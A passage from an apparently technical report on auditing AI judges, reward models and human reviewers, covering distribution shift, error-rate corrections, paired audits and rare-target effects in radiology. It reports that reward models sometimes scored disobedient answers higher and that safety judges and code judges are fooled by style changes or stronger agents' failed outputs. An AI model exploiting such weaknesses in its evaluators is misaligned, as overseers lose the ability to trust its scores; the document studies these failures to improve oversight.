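LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) studied unfamiliarity in reward models, which score each answer instead of writing a verdict. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, they tested a reward model that chose the better of two summaries. It was right 72.3% of the time when everything was in English. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when they translated only the prompts into French, Spanish and German, and to 65.7% when they translated only the summaries. Unfamiliar summaries therefore reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. But they did not retrain the model on translated summaries, so some of the loss could be due to poor translation.

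Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, did retrain their models. They created 69 distribution shifts, such as from easy to hard problems or from programming to history. In each case, they trained a reward model on the first kind of data and tested it on the second. They then measured how accurate the same base model became after training on examples of the second kind, and used the result as an estimate of its capability. The ratio of the two figures is the model's elicitation:

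elicitation = accuracy without training on the new cases / accuracy with such training.

A LLaMA 30B model that had learned to evaluate Python programs chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Its elicitation, the share of its capability that it reached, was 87%. The weak-trained Mistral judge's elicitation on strong answers was 94%.

Retraining brought accuracy close to 100% on most of the 69 shifts, so nearly all the error there came from the mismatch between training and test cases. Some of the worst errors occurred when a prompt offered a reward for disobeying an instruction. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher. These errors probably didn't come from a lack of skill, since such prompts are easy to understand.

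Clymer and colleagues recognised that retraining could make a model seem more capable than it had been. The new data might contain cues that revealed the answers, so they removed the cues they knew about. Retraining might also teach the model new skills, and they found signs of this on some simple algorithmic tasks. To limit such learning, they used at most 650 examples. By that standard, the 70,000 pairs used for the Mistral judge were far more than it needed to become familiar with strong models' answers.

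Two models that do equally well on familiar cases can differ on new ones. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which calculate a score from how much DPO has changed the probability of an answer. The ordinary models were more accurate in 52% of comparisons on familiar data but in over 90% on unfamiliar data, where they led by three points on average. These results don't apply directly to judges that write verdicts, such as the DPO-trained judges above. However, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Bu and colleagues) found a similar pattern among judges. Specially trained judges could beat GPT-4 on tests that resembled their training data, but they generalised less well. An auditor should therefore measure how much accuracy the judge in use loses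 on unfamiliar cases, even if a published figure exists for another judge with similar accuracy.

### Safety judges and the choice of cases to label

A judge's accuracy on new cases also depends on how the auditor chose them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) audited AI judges that decide whether a response to a harmful request is itself harmful. Four open models wrote the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of them. The researchers then tested four safety judges on 2,746 of these responses, half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

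Accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. For the same kind of request, one judge was right 45% of the time on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers attribute the errors to distribution shift, including differences in style between models. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) provides some support for this, finding that small changes, such as to the style of the output, could raise a safety judge's false acceptance rate by up to 24 points on the same dataset. A judge that recognises harmful content in one style but not another probably has the skill and is unfamiliar with the second style. However, the March audit did not retrain any judge on the new responses, so its results don't establish how many of the errors practice would remove.

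The choice of responses probably also made the judges look worse than they were. Most of the original responses were harmless, and labelling them all by hand would have cost too much. The researchers therefore ran another safety judge, StrongREJECT, and asked people to label only the responses it flagged as harmful. People judged 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless.) StrongREJECT had therefore misjudged nearly four-fifths of the labelled responses.

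StrongREJECT itself would score exactly 50% on an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses from this set, however accurate it was on the full set, because it had called every one of them harmful. Other judges make somewhat different errors, but they will also do badly if the same responses mislead them. The audit found signs of such shared errors. At least three of the four judges were right no more than 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong.

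An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 responses are harmful. A first judge flags 90% of the harmful responses and 10% of the harmless ones, so people have 900 of each to label. A second judge has the same overall accuracy and makes many of the same errors. Its results are as follows.

| Second judge | All 10,000 responses | The 1,800 flagged responses |
|---|---|---|
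| Harmless responses passed | 8,100 of 9,000 | 360 of 900 |
| Harmful responses passed | 100 of 1,000 | 45 of 900 |
| True acceptance rate | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Youden index | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 67.5% |

If the two judges' errors were independent, the second judge would be 90% accurate on the flagged responses too. Here its accuracy falls to 67.5% because the first judge flagged many of the harmless responses that both get wrong. This selection also makes the second judge's false acceptance rate look too low, because nobody labelled the 100 harmful responses that the first judge missed, and the second judge passes 55 of them.

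Choosing cases on which judges do well has the opposite effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also selected the 41 kinds of request, out of 100, on which the judges had been most accurate. Average accuracy on these was 70%. Some of that improvement may be luck, because keeping the highest scores raises the average even when the differences between kinds of request are random.

An auditor can correct for the first kind of selection by also labelling a random sample of the responses that the first judge did not flag. If people label 820 of the 8,200 such responses in the example, each should count ten times in the second judge's rates. The sample would contain only about ten harmful responses, so the estimate of the false acceptance rate would be imprecise. To find more, the auditor could label a larger share of the responses that received borderline scores from the first judge, and give each of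 those a correspondingly smaller weight.

The retraining test needs the same correction. The 6,642 labels would be enough to train a judge on some of the requests and test it on the rest. But if the training and test sets contain only flagged responses, the result will show how well the judge learns to correct StrongREJECT's false alarms, but not whether it can learn to catch the harmful responses StrongREJECT misses.

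## Checking whether known error rates hold for a new model

An auditor who has labelled enough of an old model's outputs knows how often the judge passes good and bad ones. The auditor could use those rates to correct the judge's scores for a new model and avoid another round of labelling. This works if the judge errs at the same rates on the new model's outputs. If the rates have changed, the correction can make a comparison of the two models less accurate than one based on the raw scores.

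### Correcting a pass rate

Let *a* be the judge's true acceptance rate, *f* its false acceptance rate and *x* the share of outputs that are good. The pass-rate formula given earlier is then *y* = *ax* + *f*(1 − *x*), and solving it for *x* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*x* = (*y* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*).

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones. If it passes 62% of a model's outputs, the corrected success rate is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 60%. The denominator, 0.70, is the Youden index.

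*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* requires the two acceptance rates to be the same on the labelled cases and on the cases being scored, but allows the share of good outputs to differ. Simpler corrections also need that share to stay the same. The judge above overstates the old model's success by two points. If a new model succeeds 65% of the time and both rates hold, the judge passes 65.5% of its outputs, an overstatement of only half a point. Subtracting two points would give 63.5%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 65%.

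The correction costs precision. If the judge scores *n* outputs and the auditor has labelled *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *x*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* − *f*)².

With 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 60% is about ±6.7 points, no matter how many outputs the judge scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* looked at seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It found that using the human labels to measure success directly would have been more precise than using them to correct the judges' results. On an easier benchmark, one judge was good enough that the correction was more precise.

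### The two parts of a comparison error

Suppose the new model really is better, but its bad outputs fool the judge more often. The figures are invented.

| | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| True acceptance rate | 90% | 90% | |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 30% | |
| Judge's pass rate | 62% | 69% | 7 points |
| Corrected with the old model's rates | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
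| Corrected with each model's own rates | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

To see where the errors come from, let *J* be the Youden index on the old model, and let δ be the extra share of the new model's outputs that the judge passes because its rates have changed:

δ = (change in true acceptance) × *x* + (change in false acceptance) × (1 − *x*),

where *x* is now the new model's success rate. The new model's pass rate is then *f* + *Jx* + δ, with *f* measured on the old model. Subtracting the old model's pass rate gives

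reported gain = *J* × true gain + δ.

The error in the reported gain is therefore

δ − (1 − *J*) × true gain.

The first term is differential error, which arises only when the judge's error rates differ between the two models. The second is shrinkage, which an imperfect judge causes even when its error rates are the same for both. In the example, differential error adds 0.10 × 0.35 = 3.5 points to the true gain of 5 points and shrinkage removes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, so the reported gain is 7 points.

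Correcting with the old rates removes the shrinkage but divides the differential error by the Youden index, leaving an error of δ/*J*, or 3.5 / 0.7 = 5 points. In this example, the corrected comparison would have been closer to the truth than the raw one only if false acceptance had risen by less than about 1.8 points or fallen by less than 10.

A judge that becomes more accurate can also mislead. If its false acceptance rate fell from 20% on the old model's outputs to 5% on the new model's, it would pass 60.25% of the new model's outputs, 1.75 points lower than for the old model, although the new model is five points better. Wrongly accepted outputs would have raised the old model's score more than the new one's.

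Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analysed the same problem in tests that compare a changed product with the current one. In his hypothetical example, the judge passes 90% of the current version's good outputs and 5% of its bad ones. The change raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%, but the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good outputs. That three-point drop turns a real gain of 2.0 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. Running more tasks only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer, so Schultzberg recommends labelling samples from both versions.

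*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) finds a similar limit in a method that ranks new models by combining AI judges' comparisons with older human ones. Past a certain point, more AI comparisons hardly reduce the uncertainty, because the scale depends on the human comparisons.

### A correction with the wrong sign

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the effect can be with real models. Two AI judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

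| Judge | Youden index on Gemma | Youden index on Qwen | Gemma's lead, raw | Gemma's lead, corrected with shared rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −12.7 points | −33.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −11.5 points | −21.8 points |

All four estimates favour the wrong model, and none of their 95% intervals includes zero. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed this confident error, but the first judge's interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

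Fiedler advises anyone comparing models to report each model's Youden index and the difference between the indices, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against using shared error rates, but a small one doesn't make them safe to use. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in Youden index included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma significantly behind.

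The formula for δ suggests one way this could happen. If a judge's true and false acceptance rates both rise by ten points, the Youden index stays the same, but the judge adds ten points to the new model's reported gain, so it makes sense to compare each rate separately across the old and new models.

### Judges of coding, web and customer-service agents

Li examined how often these problems affect comparisons of AI agents, using three datasets with different kinds of reference label. The largest was the set of software issues described earlier, for which test results supplied the labels. Three AI judges marked patches for these issues from 35 configurations of one coding agent. Before collecting the judges' verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, to represent upgrades that a developer might have to assess.

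The second dataset came from τ-bench, in which agents handle airline and retail customers. Two agents, built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempted 155 tasks four times each. An attempt counted as good if it left the database in the right state.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) supplied the third. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning in 1,302 records of four web agents, and decided whether the agent had reached its goal in each. When passing a record, even the most accurate of 12 AI judges was wrong about 30% of the time. The automatic rules that web benchmarks normally use were wrong less often when they passed a record, but they passed only 56% of the successful ones. Li used 1,106 of these records.

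To test whether a judge's errors depended on which agent produced the output, Li grouped outputs that shared a task and a reference label, such as all the failed patches for one issue, and shuffled the agents' names within each group thousands of times. If the judge treats all agents' failures alike, the real acceptance rates should vary between agents about as much as the shuffled ones. The real rates varied far more than the shuffled ones for every judge of code and customer service, but for only a minority of the judges of web agents.

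The next table shows the average size of each judge's error in comparing two agents, before and after a correction that used the other agent's rates. For the coding agents, these were the old version's rates.

| Dataset | Judges with agent-dependent errors | Error in the raw comparison | Error after reusing rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agents | 5 of 14 | 4.3 points | 6.7 points |
| Coding agents | 3 of 3 | 3.8 points | 19.5 points |
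| Customer service, airline | 4 of 4 | about 7 points | 28 points |
| Customer service, retail | 4 of 4 | about 11 points | 46 points |

Correcting with the old error rates made 59 of the 60 coding-agent comparisons worse. Before correction, differential error added an average of 6.8 points to the new version's apparent gain and shrinkage removed about four, so the two partly cancelled. The correction removed the shrinkage but enlarged the differential error, because it divided that error by the judges' Youden indices, whose medians on these pairs were only 0.19 to 0.38.

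Some of the increase is noise, because the correction divides by a small and uncertain number, which would increase the error even if a judge's rates were constant. In Li's simulations of a judge with constant rates, the correction multiplied the error by 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The increase also depends on the judge. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable before it had marked every patch, but on the patches that all four marked, reusing old rates raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

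The raw comparisons were less alarming. In 11 of the 60, the judge and the tests would have led to different decisions. In eight of these, the judge's scores showed a significant improvement that the tests did not confirm, although the test results leaned towards the new version in six of the eight. None was a significant reversal. One change to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent lowered its test-based success rate by 0.4 points, but two judges' scores showed significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

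Judges compare agents much more accurately when the agents differ widely in performance. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared 25 configurations of customer-service agents in *GAUGE*, and their main judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with verified success. The judge preferred the worse agent in under 1% of pairs that differed by at least ten points, but in 31% of closer pairs. Most upgrades change performance by less than ten points. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, also found that the data were often insufficient to tell which of two close agents was better, and that replacing the reference labels with a substitute could change which agent ranked higher.

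### Separating the tasks from the agent

A judge's false acceptance rate can differ between two agents even if it treats each patch the same way regardless of which agent wrote it. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of failed patches on easy issues and 50% on hard ones. If the old version of an agent fails on 50 easy issues and 50 hard ones, the judge's false acceptance rate is 30%. If the new version fails on only 10 easy issues and the same 50 hard ones, the rate is 43%.

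Li therefore split each comparison error into two parts. For each version, Li predicted the judge's pass rate from how often the judge had passed other agents' outputs with the same task and label. The error in the predicted gain is the task-mix part, which includes shrinkage. The rest of the comparison error is the agent-specific part. For coding agents, the agent-specific part averaged 6.4 points and the task-mix part 3.5. For web agents, the two were about equal, with the agent-specific part averaging 4.0 points and the task-mix part 4.6.

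The split is similar to decomposing accuracy into a mix term and a changed-relation term when the auditor describes each case only by its task. It has the same weakness, because the agent-specific part contains everything about a patch that the task doesn't predict, including the patch's difficulty.

The effect of other agents' success on a task also differed between datasets. Judges were less likely to accept a failed patch if many other agents had solved the issue, but more likely to accept a web agent's failure if another agent had solved the task. An auditor therefore can't assume that a pattern found in one kind of work will hold in another.

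The relation between ability and false acceptance was more consistent. After finding it in the 35 configurations, Li tested eight configurations of a different coding agent, OpenHands, on the same issues. Within issues, the rank correlation between success rate and false acceptance averaged 0.94 across the three judges, and the correlation with the Youden index was −0.94. The judges accepted failed patches from the four best configurations 18 to 28 percentage points more often than those from the other four. Leaving out any one configuration changed little. The pattern is therefore not limited to one agent, but a new set of issues would have been a stronger test.

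### A judge with a stricter standard

The largest reversal was in customer service. According to the database, the GPT-4o agent was 9.0 points worse than the Claude agent on retail tasks, but GPT-6 Sol judged it 17.8 points better.

The written policy prohibited agents from both messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database check didn't test for this, but the judge was instructed to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations across both domains and cited this rule in about 111 of them. It never cited the rule when rejecting a successful GPT-4o conversation.

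Li's figures imply that the judge rejected about 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had accepted the 111, its rejection rate for Claude would have been about 61%, so this rule alone could account for the whole difference between the agents.

The judge made these rejections by applying the rule it was given, so neither a capability gap nor unfamiliarity usefully explains them. Training on database labels would teach the judge to overlook the habit, and the errors would disappear as if practice had fixed them. Before an auditor can diagnose the remaining errors, someone has to decide whether breaking the rule makes a conversation bad, then make the prompt and the reference labels agree.

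### Which cause the pattern points to

Failed patches from better agents may fool the judges because their flaws are harder to find, or only because the patches are unfamiliar. Li neither asked the judges to fix the issues themselves nor retrained them on new responses, so the results can't directly distinguish these explanations.

If unfamiliarity were the main problem, judges should wrongly accept more patches from the newer of the eight OpenHands submissions, whatever the agents' ability. Two of the weakest configurations were among the later ones, and the rank correlation between date and success rate is only about 0.44. False acceptance followed success rate much more closely than that, so it can't have followed date equally well. This slightly favours a capability gap as the explanation. But there are only eight submissions, and a date is a crude measure of how unfamiliar a patch is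 to a judge whose training data is secret.

The judges may also have lacked information. They saw only the issue and the patch, and could neither run the code nor read the rest of the project. Bodhwani and colleagues found that a judge that saw the task and the agent's tool calls distinguished successful conversations from failed ones moderately well, while one that saw neither did no better than chance. The two judges' instructions also differed, so access to evidence may not explain the whole difference. Still, giving a judge more evidence might remove some of its errors without making it more capable.

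Coding agents usually end with a message describing their work, and a confident message might persuade a judge to accept a bad patch. Li ruled out this explanation with an experiment that randomly varied whether judges saw the agent's own message, a message from the same agent about another issue, or none. Seeing the agent's own message changed average false acceptance by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of these changes was significant. The original judges had seen no messages, so whatever misled them was in the patches or the labels.

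The labels are a concern because tests sometimes fail patches that work. If better agents write more such patches, even a perfect judge would appear to accept more of their failures. Li gave a sample of disputed patches to another model, GPT-5.5, along with the maintainers' fix. It rated 41 of 175 accepted "failures" (23%) as correct, at about the same rate for weak and strong agents. Adjusting for its verdicts lowered average false acceptance by two to four points and hardly changed the relation with the agents' ability. However, GPT-5.5 may share the judges' errors. Li had prepared 489 patches for two people to review, but they had not yet labelled any.

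The study is also observational, and the better configurations differ from the weaker ones in their models, computing budgets and settings, any of which might affect how a failed patch looks. Training could contribute too, since even people accept more bad outputs from some models after those models are trained on human feedback.

### Auditing both versions on the same tasks

Since old rates are unsafe to reuse without a check, Li recommends a paired audit. The auditor draws tasks at random, obtains reference labels for both versions' outputs on each one, and calculates the difference in success. The judge's verdicts on all the tasks can then refine the estimate:

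estimated gain = labelled gain + λ × (judged gain on all tasks − judged gain on the audited tasks).

Suppose the labels show a gain of four points on 80 audited tasks, while the judge reports a gain of eight points on those tasks and seven on the full set. The audited tasks seem to have favoured the new version slightly, so with λ = 0.3 the estimate falls from four points to 3.7. Because the auditor chose the tasks at random, the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the judge's errors depend on the version. In practice, auditors choose λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, and the resulting intervals are somewhat too narrow when the audit covers only about 20 tasks.

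The judge saved little labelling. For the coding agents, it narrowed the 95% interval from an 80-task audit from 14.9 points to 14.2. For web agents, it narrowed the interval by 13%. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between judged and true differences on individual tasks. With the judge, each label narrows the interval as much as 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels would without it. Successive versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, and those tasks provide no evidence about which version is better. In the coding comparisons, the median ρ was only 0.21.

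Detecting a small gain requires a large audit, with or without a judge. Suppose two versions have different outcomes on a quarter of tasks and the new one is five points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement on future tasks, an auditor would need to label about 778 tasks without a judge. With a judge whose ρ is 0.46, the median for web agents, the number falls to 613. Both are more than the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

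Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, offer another way to use a small number of new labels. Their method estimates the new model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, using the labelled outputs to limit the values the error rates can take. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The labelled outputs still have to come from the model under evaluation.

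Checking the judge on old outputs can't replace checking it on the new version's outputs. Some monitoring systems regularly give the judge the same labelled set to see whether its verdicts have changed. Li points out that this can reveal a change in the judge, but not errors that only the new version's outputs cause.

An auditor can also use the labels from a paired audit to check whether the judge's error rates have changed, but only roughly. If a model succeeds 65% of the time, about 28 of 80 outputs are bad, so an estimated false acceptance rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 17 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, the auditor needs about 290 bad outputs from each model, which means labelling about 830 of the new model's outputs. With that many labels, the auditor could estimate the new model's success rate to within about three points from the labels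 alone and would no longer need the correction.

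## Separating the two causes in human evaluators

An auditor can train two copies of an AI judge on different outputs and compare them, but can't copy a human code reviewer. A reviewer who has practised on the new model's patches can't become unfamiliar with them again, and may remember patches from one test to the next. Two reviewers also differ in ways unrelated to practice. An auditor therefore has to compare groups of people, or the same people under different conditions.

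### Crossing expertise with experience

One design is to group evaluators by both general skill and experience with the new kind of case, then give everyone the same outputs and amount of time. The false acceptance rates below are invented.

| | Three months with the new model's patches | No experience of them |
|---|---|---|
| Senior engineers | 25% | 40% |
| Junior engineers | 45% | 60% |

Experience lowers false acceptance by 15 points in both rows, which suggests that distribution mismatch causes that much of a newcomer's error. Seniority lowers it by 20 points. The 25% that remains for experienced senior engineers is an estimate of their capability gap after three months. If experience had helped only the senior engineers, a possible explanation would be that the juniors lacked the background to learn from it.

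The comparison misleads if managers gave the new model's patches to their best reviewers, because the effect of those reviewers' skill then looks like an effect of experience with the patches. It is better to assign reviewers to the new patches at random. Nobody can assign seniority at random, so the effect of expertise will always be less certain than the effect of experience.

In existing groups of evaluators, those with more expertise usually have more experience too. A 2026 pilot study, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, found that trainees detected 53.3% of the suspicious cases and radiologists with up to ten years in their post detected 72.2%. But the trainees had read mammograms for seven months on average, so they had less training and had also read far fewer mammograms. Grouping the radiologists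 by weekly caseload doesn't isolate experience either, because busy readers may apply a stricter standard or work in different clinics. The only significant difference between the caseload groups favoured the less busy readers, who correctly cleared 74.6% of normal mammograms, compared with 58.8% for those who read 101–200 cases a week.

The number of people limits these comparisons more than the number of cases does. Suppose reviewers' underlying false acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and each reviewer judges 50 bad patches. With eight reviewers in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference between groups is about 15 points. Unlimited patches per reviewer would only reduce it to about 13 points.

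### Adding practice and varying the time

Testing the same people before and after practice controls for stable differences between them. The auditor randomly assigns half the reviewers to practise on the new model's patches, seeing the reference label after each one, and the other half to practise equally long on the old model's patches. Both groups then judge fresh patches from the new model. The second group is necessary because people also improve as they get used to the test, and may try harder when someone is watching. If reviewers' true improvements have a standard deviation of five points, then with eight people per group and 50 bad patches per test, the difference between the groups' average improvements has a margin of error of about 12 points. With 200 bad patches per test, the margin falls to about 7.5 points.

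A bare label shows reviewers which patches were bad, while a senior engineer's explanation of each bug may also teach them how concurrent programs fail. Because explanations are more likely to add skill, the auditor should choose one kind of feedback in advance and report it. It also makes sense to include all reviewers, or a random sample, rather than those who did worst in the first test, because some of the worst scores will have been bad luck and would improve without practice.

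To find out how many errors come from haste, the auditor can randomly assign each patch a time limit of ten or forty minutes. If the longer limit cuts false acceptance from 50% to 20% without practice, most of the errors came from lack of time. As with an AI judge's reasoning time, reviewers may spend some of the extra minutes just getting used to the new code, so it makes sense to test both limits before and after practice.

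### Where people lack the skill

Some of the clearest evidence of missing skill comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field answered them. Skilled people with doctoral-level training in other fields also answered them, and did far worse than the experts even though they could search the web freely and take their time.

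Unfamiliarity with exams can't explain much of this, since the outsiders had taken difficult exams in their own fields. They lacked more than facts they could have looked up, and probably couldn't tell which facts mattered or how to combine them. Several years of study would have taught them this, but a few dozen practice questions would not have.

GPQA measured whether people could answer questions, not whether they could judge someone else's answers. These abilities are related but distinct, as they are in AI judges. To measure the false acceptance rate directly, an auditor would give the same two groups a mix of right and wrong AI answers to mark.

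People can also be unable to judge a case only because they have too little time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) chose two tasks that careful people would do poorly alone but much better with a language model's help. One used specialised exam questions on subjects the participants didn't know. The other used questions about long passages that anyone could understand, and the researchers made it hard by allowing only five minutes. An extra half-hour would help far more with the passages than with the exam questions.

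### Skill that depends on familiar cases

Experiments on chess players suggest that skill and familiarity overlap. Chase and Simon (1973) showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Strong players did much better than weak ones when the position came from a real game, but the advantage almost disappeared when the experimenters placed the pieces at random. The strong players had evidently learned to recognise groups of pieces that often occur together, and did not have better memories in general.

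Gobet and Simon (1996) later pooled the results of many such experiments and found that strong players still have a small advantage on random positions. They attributed this to familiar groups of pieces that turn up by chance even on a random board, because players who know more patterns notice more of these groups.

Judging a position differs from remembering it, and a grandmaster would still choose better moves than a beginner from a random position. But a senior engineer's skill may also depend partly on patterns in human-written code. If a new model arranges its code differently, the engineer's performance could fall towards a junior's. The drop would look like a lack of skill, although practice might restore much of the advantage.

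An auditor could borrow the idea of the random board by rewriting a set of patches so that each keeps its bug but loses the usual names and layout. Senior and junior engineers would then judge both versions. The rewritten patches will be harder for everyone, so the auditor would compare the gap between the two groups on each version. If the seniors' advantage shrinks on the rewritten patches, part of it came from recognising familiar code.

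### When bad cases are rare

Evaluators may also do worse in actual use than in validation because a smaller share of the outputs are bad. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this effect in 2005 with pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. Only ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the share of targets that each group missed.

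| Pictures with a target | No corrections | Corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people had seen the rare target but had already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. When they could correct their answers, the remaining rise in misses, from 4% to 10%, was not statistically significant, though a test with ten people could easily fail to detect a real effect. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explain misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, because their volunteers took less than three seconds per picture.

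Later work tested this in a working clinic. Screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms with known answers into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they added the cases slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. In the table, passing a mammogram means reporting it as normal.

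| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers passed (false acceptance rate) | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms passed (true acceptance rate) | 80% | 73% |
| Youden index | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Lack of skill explains few of the extra misses. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The second result is weaker evidence, because each cancer had six readers in the laboratory and only one in the clinic.

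The radiologists also passed more normal mammograms in the clinic, although that difference was not significant. This pattern suggests they needed stronger signs before reporting a problem. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory research by Gur and colleagues in which rarity changed readers' confidence ratings but not how well they could separate cancers from normal cases overall. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes the same pattern in visual search generally, where rarity tends to reduce both correct detections and false alarms. The Youden index was 11 points lower in the clinic, but with 50 mammograms of each kind, chance could easily produce that difference.

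The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. The location probably mattered little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 335 radiologists who read sets of test mammograms either at workshops or at their own clinics, and found no significant overall difference. But all of them knew they were taking a test, so the results can't show whether people are more careful when they know. Attention may also differ. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for common or rare targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

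### Is rarity a form of unfamiliarity?

The radiologists' extra misses in the clinic seem to come from the conditions of the work, like errors made in haste, rather than from distribution mismatch. The mix of cases did differ from that in the laboratory, but the radiologists had between five and thirty years of experience, all gained in the clinic. If practice on ordinary cases could remove these errors, it should have done so already.

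However, practice in a clinic provides little feedback, since a radiologist may learn of a missed cancer only years later or not at all. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved the detection of rare targets. This also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain may have come from a lower threshold for reporting a target.

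When one type of failure is rare, it is harder to tell whether evaluators miss it because it is rare or because they are unfamiliar with it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They had hardly ever seen the rarest items, so they may not have known what to look for.

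An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing players the rarest items often, with feedback, and then making them rare again. If players kept finding the items, unfamiliarity would explain the earlier misses. If detection fell back towards 27%, rarity itself would explain them. A software company could run the same test with an uncommon type of bug.

Rarity doesn't increase misses in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggested that the task may have been too easy. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction for rarity and has to measure how the evaluators perform when bad outputs are as rare as they are in actual use.

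### Hiding known cases in ordinary work

The clinic study also shows how to take that measurement. Evans and colleagues gave each inserted mammogram a fictitious name and number, and kept the patient's true year of birth. Radiologists learned that a case was part of the study only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. Nobody reported recognising an inserted case beforehand. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and the researchers blocked any official interpretation of the inserted cases.

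For code review, the auditor would get the reviewers' general consent in advance, insert patches with known bugs under ordinary-looking names, and make sure that no approved patch could reach the product. With fifty such patches, the auditor could estimate a false acceptance rate of 30% to within about 13 percentage points. The auditor would have to add them slowly, because raising the share of bad patches from, say, one in a hundred to one in ten would remove the rarity whose effect the test is meant to measure.

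The auditor can then give the same reviewers an announced test with the same kind of patches, half of which are bad. If reviewers catch kinds of bugs in the test that they miss at work, they have the skill to find them. Comparing the rates of false and true acceptance in the two settings helps to identify why they miss these bugs at work. If both rates are higher at work, reviewers have probably become more willing to approve patches in general. If only false acceptance is higher, they may be reading less carefully.

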